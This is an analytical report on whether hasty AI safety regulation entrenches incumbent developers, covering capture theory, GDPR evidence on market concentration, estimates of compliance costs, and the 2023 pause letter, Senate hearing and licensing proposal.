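# Do urgent calls for AI safety rules entrench the largest AI developers?

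## The charge, and how haste could favour the largest developers

AI safety rules are laws and official procedures meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They range from a duty to publish risk assessments to licensing, under which a developer needs government permission to train or release a model. Since 2023, some companies that would have to obey such rules have asked governments for them, often adding that little time is left. Critics reply that rules made quickly and with those companies' help will protect them from competition.

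On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay suggesting that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he objected to the fixed cost, which big laboratories can absorb but which is too high for the many small custom models that businesses now use. They add that safety advocates consider small models risky too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. They also observe that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay of this kind there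 was still no new law, so the call for speed had not yet entrenched anyone through legislation.

Sacks had made the accusation more fully in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

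In this report, an incumbent is a company already among the few that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A challenger is a company, university or open-source group that competes with the incumbents or might do so later. Incumbents build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Many challengers rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, steers its own regulation to its own benefit. Entrenchment means that it becomes lastingly harder to catch up with or displace the incumbents than it would otherwise have been. Capture without entrenchment can happen when an industry talks legislators out of a rule. Entrenchment can also happen without capture, since a rule that no company lobbied for may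 still make the incumbents harder to displace.

An urgency argument is a claim that there is no time for the usual hearings, consultation, publication and votes. Some people use it to call for new controls, saying that dangerous AI will arrive before slow procedures finish (safety-based urgency). Others use it to oppose controls or to seek public help for AI companies, saying that a rival country, in practice China, will otherwise win the AI race (race-based urgency). Both arguments can lead officials to skip the same steps.

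### What capture theory predicts

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit from how it runs. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, though almost everyone who uses it now cites him. Stigler argued that a powerful industry would want rules rather than cash because newcomers share in a subsidy, whereas a limit on entry keeps them out. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry as much, but existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and he pointed to the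 Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

Stigler's statistical test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He found stricter limits where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks. Private interest and public concern about road damage therefore both shaped the rules, and both kinds of motive may lie behind a safety law too.

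The public puts up with this for a reason the political economist Mancur Olson gave in 1965: small groups with a lot at stake organise, while large groups whose members each have little at stake do not. The oil quotas cost each of some 200 million Americans about $25 a year, too little to bring a voter to a hearing but enough in total for refiners to keep a lobbyist there. In AI the weaker side may be harder still to organise. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that politics underrepresents entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market.

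None of this requires anyone to lie. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, illustrated this in his article *Bootleggers and Baptists* with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws out of conviction, bootleggers supported them because they removed the legal competition, and regulators were content because they were easy to administer. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and incumbents as the bootleggers. It calls many of the advocates "undoubtedly sincere" but says the result is the same as if industry had lobbied directly.

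According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), industries oppose new regulation too often for the theory of regulatory capture to explain how rules begin. A company's support for a rule is therefore some evidence about the rule, but the theory cannot predict which AI laws incumbents will seek and which they will fight.

Stigler also listed what stops an industry from getting everything it wants. Procedural safeguards impose delay and expense. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Powerful outsiders also have influence. For example, small communities won television channels that the industry's revenue alone would not have justified. These checks all take time, and officials who write a measure over a weekend can skip the procedure and never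 hear from the small firms or the outsiders. Stigler did not draw this conclusion about haste, but it follows from his account.

Two recent papers apply the theory to AI. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025, *AI & Society*) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably create, and criticises several proposed remedies. The conditions Metcalf names are rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an industry that knows far more than its regulators. His definition of capture is stricter than the one above because it requires powerful organisations to use regulation to enrich themselves *unjustly*. These conditions are reasons to expect capture, but each rule still has to be examined to see whether it happened.

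In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) describes a pattern in which people greet a new technology with wonder, then dread it, then legislate. The Catholic Church first hailed the printing press as a "divine art" and later required papal authorisation for new books. In 1954 American senators held hearings on comic books and juvenile crime, and the publishers adopted a restrictive code to head off government regulation. Dickinson argues that frightened legislators depend on the largest companies for expertise and produce laws that those companies can accept. Most of his examples concern media, where people feared moral corruption, so they are weaker evidence about a technology that might cause physical harm on a large scale. He describes lawmaking as already slow and prone to capture, and instead of slowing it further he would rely mostly on the general law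 of fraud, contracts and injury, which courts adapt case by case.

### Four channels from haste to entrenchment

Two of the channels, fixed compliance costs and one-sided drafting, also exist in slow lawmaking, so haste can worsen them but does not create them. Speed contributes more to broad official discretion and to rules that preserve the current ranking of competitors, though slow lawmaking can produce these too.

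Fixed costs are the simplest way a rule can favour large companies. An audit or a safety team costs much the same whatever the size of the company paying for it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion and 20 per cent at one with $50 million. The smaller company may then raise its prices, withdraw its product or never launch it, which leaves the incumbent with less competition. Dickinson's example is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it lacked the means to comply. The usual size of such effects has to be measured.

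Speed adds to this because regulators need time to find out who the small firms are and what they do before they can fit a rule to them. Yandle noticed that regulators already prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A deadline gives them more reason to choose such rules. A short compliance period also helps any company that already does what the rule requires. Karpf (2026) makes this point about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that it wants the government to impose on everyone the testing and auditing it has already adopted. But an exemption can be written quickly. A threshold of computing power, cost, revenue or capability, below which a rule does not apply, can fit in one sentence of a bill.

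One-sided drafting can begin when officials who know little about a technology turn to the people who build it for advice. Those people describe their own practices as the responsible standard, the officials write that standard into the rules, and competitors with a different design or less money struggle to meet it. For example, the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that companies such as Scale AI set, or helped to set, many standards for validating safety at the British and American AI safety institutes.

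Haste further limits who can shape a law, because outsiders take part through public hearings and comment periods. Dickinson's main case is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, which the state legislature could not have amended once voters approved it. Legislators rushed through their own law to forestall the vote, relying in part, Dickinson says, on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law had vague definitions, imposed costs that fell hardest on small firms, and left room for the dominant platforms to argue that it did not apply to them. Dickinson's own account weakens the example, however. By his description, the newspaper article he cites for the lobbyists' drafting concerns wording proposed for the ballot initiative, not the law. He adds that the law did expand people's rights and that nobody need have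 acted in bad faith. He also finds the same pattern in the long implementation stage, when large companies had time to comment on draft rules, fund white papers and hire former officials, so a slow process lets more people take part but also favours those with more money.

Large developers can also use ordinary public consultations to seek an advantage over competitors. In March 2025, OpenAI responded to a public request for comment from the White House science office by calling DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, "state-controlled" and recommending that the government ban its models.

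Wide discretion can favour companies with access to officials. When a law or order gives an official power without criteria for using it, each decision depends on what that official hears and from whom. A company with staff in Washington can explain its product, learn early what will satisfy the official and ask for an exception. A university group or a foreign startup may not know that a decision is pending. Emergency measures tend to grant such power because nobody has had time to write the criteria. If the official doesn't publish reasons for a decision, a rival also has little to challenge in court.

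Dickinson describes an early version of the problem. The English Crown had punished seditious printing after the fact, but pamphlets spread faster than officials could find them, so it began requiring approval in advance. The Star Chamber, a royal court, required a licence for every book and limited the number of printers, which left those who had permission with fewer competitors. Slow rulemaking can also give officials discretion. Dickinson notes that American agencies find formal rulemaking so slow and legally risky that many avoid it and govern through guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. Discretion does not always favour an incumbent, since an official who can grant a company an exception can also single it out.

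A rule can also lock in today's market, usually through a fixed threshold. Policy researcher Dean Ball estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A threshold that covers only the largest companies now will therefore cover much smaller ones later, including some that cannot comply. Sacks made that objection in October 2026 to a draft bill that he called "Anthropic-written", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total calculation used to train a model. Fixed thresholds can also miss frontier models. Ball points out that many would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but got much of their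 ability from a later stage of training.

Rules written in haste can become permanent through neglect. People writing an emergency rule choose a number they can measure today and put off revising it, and the revision may never happen. Yandle explained that a regulation is the product of a hard-won political bargain, and those who gained from it will defend it. An expiry date or a scheduled review would solve most of this problem. Mandatory pauses are harder to judge. If every company waits 90 days, the leader keeps its lead, but if only the companies at the frontier wait, those behind can close the gap.

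### Who makes the charge, and what they would do instead

People who agree on little else about AI make this accusation. Some are scholars of AI ethics and critics of corporate power, who see safety talk as a way for companies to choose their own supervision. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) treats the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law. AI Now contends that official interest in extreme risks "served to further cement" government's ties with the industry, through efforts that were mostly voluntary and led by companies. Karpf doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic could stay independent when Anthropic pays several times as much. These critics want stronger public power over large firms. Karpf wants tougher enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, while *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and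 colleagues, 2025) calls for an explicitly anti-capitalist programme of redistribution and democratic control over the technology.

Many of these critics worry mainly that no rules will be passed. In interviews with 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the main fear was that regulatory capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 said that industry influences policy through agenda-setting. Sacks, by contrast, uses “regulatory capture” to mean too much regulation.

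Advocates of open models fear that safety rules will shut them out. After Anthropic published an account of a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, a US senator called for tougher rules. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun thinks the goal is to exclude open-source competitors. His side wants rules that leave people free to publish and modify models, and some of its supporters also have a commercial interest in such rules. The technology blog Techdirt, which shares the worry about a "regulatory moat", quotes a report that executives who privately argued for open models worked at companies that build such models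 or sell hardware to their users.

Free-market critics want fewer new rules, but they disagree about what should replace them. Sacks prefers to discipline developers through product liability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Ball would let government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and would shield certified developers from liability when users misuse their models. R Street favours private standards and insurance. Ball's shield could favour the companies that can most easily afford certification, so preferring markets does not remove the risk of entrenchment.

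### Motive, effect and the questions for each case

Much of the public quarrel is about sincerity. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected the capture accusation in October 2025 and that Hoffman, an investor, came to Anthropic's defence. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic. A company's motives are therefore a poor guide to whom a rule will benefit, and even a company that backs a rule for selfish reasons can find that it helps a competitor. The accusation is also a political tool. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends equal suspicion of companies that argue for regulation and companies that argue against it.

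Any entrenchment also has to be weighed against a rule's benefits. A rule that prevented a catastrophe could be well worth having even if it put some startups out of business.

The useful questions are about what happened in a given case. Who said there was no time, and were they asking for a control or for exemption from one? Which ordinary step did officials skip? If they skipped none, haste cannot explain what followed. Whom did they consult before the text was settled? Who lost out, including companies that left the market and users who lost a product? Who gained more than they would have under a slower process?

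That comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe the slower process. Dickinson accuses eager legislators of what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy, judging a flawed reality against an ideal instead of an available alternative. Critics of haste can make the same mistake by idealizing the slower process, which would also have involved lobbyists and would sometimes have produced no rule.

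## Compliance costs and market concentration: what has been measured

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a good test of the claim that compliance costs favour large companies. It limits what companies of any size may do with personal data, and economists have data from before and after it took effect.

The GDPR was also introduced slowly. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and enforcement began on 25 May 2018, after companies had been given two years to adjust. Its effects on competition are therefore those of a law made without haste, and we can't use them to measure how much worse a rushed law would be.

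### Small suppliers under the GDPR

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors usually receive some personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018. The study's software visited each site repeatedly, appearing as a user in France, and recorded every vendor the browser contacted. One week after GDPR enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so most sites seem to have waited until the end of the two-year preparation period to act.

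The sites tended to keep the big vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent. Ten equal companies would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The index rose from 146 to 171 (17 per cent) for all vendors together and from 348 to 436 (25 per cent) in advertising. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

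By the end of 2018 most of this had disappeared. The overall index was 0.6 per cent above its starting level, and sites used about as many vendors as before. Advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. That is weak evidence of entrenchment, but the recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have returned to their old habits because nobody punished them. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 per cent a year before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected sites. They trust the one-week figures more than the year-end ones.

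The study also points to a mechanism other than fixed costs, since the small vendors lost business because websites dropped them, whether or not they could afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems less of a legal risk. If so, a rule can hurt a small company that could easily pay for compliance, and perhaps even one that is exempt. A threshold in an AI law can spare a startup the paperwork, but a bank worried about legal risk may still not buy from it.

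The evidence on mobile apps is more dramatic and more disputed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them during 2018. The rate of new app releases fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that GDPR kept out future successes as well as failures. Of 650 German developers surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

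The GDPR applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps to compare. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the study probably overstates the number of exits for this reason, and that other causes may better explain the changes in the Play Store. The evidence for a drop in new apps is stronger, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store. Google's policies can't explain that drop, although a general slowdown in the app business might. Fewer apps does not necessarily mean a more concentrated market, since by Janßen and colleagues' reasoning, the apps that left were mostly ones that few people used. The drop in new apps is more worrying than the exits, because some of the apps that never launched might have grown into serious competitors.

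### Which firms pay most

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) studied how the costs of complying with American regulation as a whole, rather than a single law like the GDPR, vary with firm size. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with government pay data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. On their narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wage bill on compliance.

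That share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At firms with around 500 employees, it was 47 per cent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small firms and the fall to fixed costs, since a large firm can hand the work to full-time specialists. They found no sign that differences in enforcement between large and small firms played a part.

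On average, therefore, the smallest firms do not suffer most from American regulation, contrary to popular belief, since exemptions protect them. A company is worse placed when it has outgrown the exemptions but can't yet spread the cost over a large business.

The data cover only existing firms, so they miss anyone whom regulation discouraged from starting one. They also exclude outside lawyers and do not separate the one-off cost of learning the rules from ongoing costs. Headcount is a poor measure of size in AI, where much of the money goes on chips.

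### A worked example

Suppose a safety rule costs each developer it covers $2 million a year. The table shows what share of its spending each of three developers would pay, first if the rule covers everyone and then if it covers only developers that spend more than $100 million a year. The numbers are invented.

| Invented developer | Yearly spending | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $100 million threshold |
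|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Mid-sized challenger | $50 million | 4% | 0% |
| Startup | $2 million | 100% | 0% |

Without a threshold, the startup would have to double its budget to comply and would presumably close. The challenger would spend a hundred times as large a share of its budget on compliance as the large lab. With the threshold, only the large lab pays anything, so fixed compliance costs no longer put the two smaller firms at a disadvantage. If anything, the rule slightly favours them.

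Compliance costs still matter near the threshold. A challenger that spends $95 million and wants to spend $105 million would face a $2 million compliance bill, equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on the extra $10 million. That bill would be 1.9 per cent of its total spending, nearly 50 times the large lab's share. The challenger might stay small, or sell itself to a company already above the threshold, which would leave the incumbents with one fewer competitor. Lighter duties just above the threshold would reduce the problem.

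Ball's estimate of falling costs implies that more companies will reach a fixed threshold over time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power and money behind AI, warns that regulators will have to raise a computing threshold or cope with a large number of models above it.

Users of open-weight models face a different danger. The startup in the table probably adapts a model published by a larger developer, which may be above the threshold. If the law makes that developer responsible for how others use the model, it may stop releasing weights. The startup then loses the model its product depends on, even though it has no compliance costs of its own.

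Rules need not impose duties on every company that adapts a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses a rule that would count a modification only if it used more than 15 per cent of the computing power that went into the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of about $100 million, a modification would count only if it cost more than $15 million, and few small companies would spend close to that much.

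### What frontier AI rules might cost

Estimates of compliance costs for AI are much less reliable than the GDPR evidence, and some of the best-known figures are for AI systems in general. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 per cent figure dates from 2021, three years before the Act became law. Neither figure helps much in estimating compliance costs for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model.

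The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) compared the cost of meeting the strictest requirements then under negotiation with the total investment in a general-purpose model, for models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. Compliance came to between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of that investment. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than those being negotiated, so it had a reason to welcome a low estimate, though it calls its assumptions very conservative.

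American estimates of compliance costs tend to be in hours. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that three industry groups called this far too low. The head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who has no obvious knowledge of frontier labs, guessed that it would cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

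Official estimates of this kind have a bad record, with errors in both directions. The same essay cites federal auditors who found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. It also reports estimates from three chatbots asked to act as compliance officers, which were generally higher than the government's. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used a similar method and estimated $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. However, that bill dealt with automated decisions across ordinary business, and chatbot estimates cannot replace figures from company accounts.

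The duties states have enacted for frontier developers look more like the Commerce Department's reporting rule than like licensing. For instance, the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York for reporting safety incidents.

Training a frontier model costs far more than compliance. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections, partly from a consultancy, of $1 billion to $3 billion per model in late 2027.

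Even these sums leave out most of the computing that goes into developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of models it released. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

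The highest guess for the cost of the reporting rule is $815,500 a year, about 0.002 per cent of Anthropic's current spending of close to $40 billion a year. MiniMax, a Chinese challenger, spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, and the same bill would have been about 0.6 per cent of that. If the guess is fifty times too low, compliance would cost about $41 million, which is 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's spending and 29 per cent of MiniMax's research computing bill. The uncertainty in these estimates therefore hardly matters for the incumbents but matters a great deal for their smaller competitors, which is a good reason for thresholds.

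These figures all cover staff and paperwork. Counts of compliance hours don't include the sales and time a developer loses while it waits if a government must approve a model before release.

### How concentrated frontier AI already is

Frontier AI became concentrated without any licensing rule. Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain why in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so the average cost falls as a company grows. Computing power, data and skilled researchers are scarce. Companies that start early gain an advantage, and technology giants invest in the leading labs, as Microsoft did in OpenAI and Alphabet did in Anthropic. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could,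 but they expected intense competition behind the frontier.

Three years later, several companies still compete at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, all with wide margins of error. If those five were the whole market, its Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be about 2,200, compared with 348 for web advertising before the GDPR. The comparison is rough and overstates the concentration of computing power in general, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together use less than half of the world's supply.

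Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon. Google is one of Anthropic's main competitors. A new lab would probably also have to rent from companies that own or finance its rivals.

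Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of this computing power, and the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

Capability is much less concentrated than money. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag in hacking ability is somewhat longer, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. But public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

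Z.ai, a company behind the frontier, spent $216 million on research computing in the year to June 2025, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's spending in 2024. It makes the open-weight model that leads Epoch AI's hacking ranking. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip costly experiments by reading published research, training on the output of frontier models, or knowing that something is possible. They had data on only three companies and regard the evidence as inconclusive.

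All this can weaken the charge that safety rules entrench the largest developers. A company that can raise several hundred million dollars for a training run can afford another million for reports and audits, and companies without that kind of money weren't going to compete at the frontier even without the rules. Vipra and Korinek even treat concentration as a reason to regulate, because customers with few alternatives can't easily punish a developer for poor safety by switching.

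But critics can use the same facts to argue that, with only about five companies in the lead, losing one potential competitor harms competition more than losing one of the 165 advertising vendors in the GDPR study. A small barrier can protect the leaders if it stops the few companies close to catching up, many of which publish open weights. Compliance costs are unlikely to stop them, but a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release might, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

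Defenders of safety rules have the better argument on reporting and audit duties, provided that a threshold exempts small firms and someone keeps it up to date. The cost figures are much less reassuring about licensing, where delay could matter more than money. If approval took one month for an incumbent that knew the regulator well and six months for a challenger that didn't, a four-month lag behind the incumbent would grow to nine months.

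## The 2023 call to license frontier models

The accusation that safety rules protect the leading AI companies became the subject of a public dispute in 2023. Between March and July, campaigners asked labs to halt the training of larger models, OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for licensing, and researchers from several leading labs helped write a detailed licensing proposal.

### A letter, a hearing and a sentence

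The first of these requests was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also called for new regulators, official tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had come.

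Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academic researchers in AI, signed the letter, but Communications of the ACM noted that the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet, did not. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that it was helpful for people to begin debating how to make AI development safer.

A pause would probably have hurt OpenAI most. Because the limit was set at GPT-4's level, competitors could have kept training until they reached it while OpenAI waited. Spinellis.gr's *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* makes this objection and adds that many of the companies that stood to gain appear among the signatories' affiliations. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, also signed. His foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open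 letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In July 2023 he announced a competing company, xAI. Fortune reported that Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer who runs the company Landing AI, called a government pause "anti-competitive", but that description fits this proposal badly if it means helping the leader.

OpenAI made its own request two months later, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and he wanted audits by independent experts.

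Altman wanted a threshold below which startups, individual researchers and open-source developers could work under lighter rules. He said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to base the threshold on capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe. He warned against burdens that OpenAI could carry but a smaller company could not, and said "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google.

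Speakers at the hearing repeatedly raised the danger of capture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported licensing, warned that rules might do nothing except "keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that rules can help big companies get bigger. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to lead, Altman saw a danger but also a benefit, because a few companies are easier to watch. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to send the names of people who would be qualified. The offer, which he made in public at a senator's request, is a small example of the access that worries critics of capture.

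Altman was also less hurried than some of the senators. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, which might take a long time to arrive, while Senator Chris Coons said that Congress could not afford to be as late with AI as it had been with social media. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, used urgency to argue against a new agency. She said existing regulators could deal with present risks immediately, and she did not want to slow them down. IBM preferred rules on particular uses of AI, so large companies disagreed about licensing.

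The hearing was an ordinary step that lawmakers in a hurry can skip, but some observers still thought Congress was moving too fast. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that the licensing proposal wasn't ready, and reported that Blumenthal had called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs". OpenAI had therefore gained at least some goodwill before anyone had written a rule.

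Later in May, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the NZ Herald reported. On 30 May he joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports that the other signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

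The sentence contained no specific policy proposal. Critics objected to its emphasis and timing. A commentary in Fortune (2023) criticized it for directing attention away from propaganda and bias. Tech Policy Press pointed out that Altman had recently suggested EU regulation might drive OpenAI out of Europe. That makes it look as though he preferred distant controls to immediate ones, but someone who sincerely thought future systems were far more dangerous than current ones might take the same position. His complaint about Europe is also poor evidence of a plan to exclude competitors, because he was resisting rules there.

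### The licensing proposal and its own warnings

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described how a licensing system might work. Seven of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and most of the others worked at universities or policy institutes. Anton Korinek, one of the lead authors, also published work with Jai Vipra that year on the tendency towards natural monopoly.

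The case for special rules rests on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once many people have access, and models spread quickly. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its parameters on several websites. Rules that apply only where someone uses AI, for instance in a hospital, would come too late to deal with some of these risks.

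Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to begin with safety standards, which companies, academics, consumer representatives and others would develop together. Regulators would also need information from developers, through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. To make developers comply, governments could start with voluntary certification, then let an authority fine companies or bar them from the market, and finally require licences. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that it could overburden the developers of 2023.

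A licence could cover release alone, as with a new drug, or training as well. Training might be included because a thief could steal a model before its release, or because a company could use a powerful model internally and never release it. The United States already has controls at this stage in other fields. An experimental aircraft needs a certificate before anyone may test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. An AI developer might have to show that its security was good enough and assess the risks before each training run.

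Two of the suggested safety standards would affect competition in opposite ways. The first would stop developers from making large jumps in capability, perhaps by limiting the computing power used to train a new model to some multiple of what was used for the largest model known to be safe. This limit would restrain the leading developer before it restrained those catching up. The second would require developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which would most burden challengers that release open-weight models.

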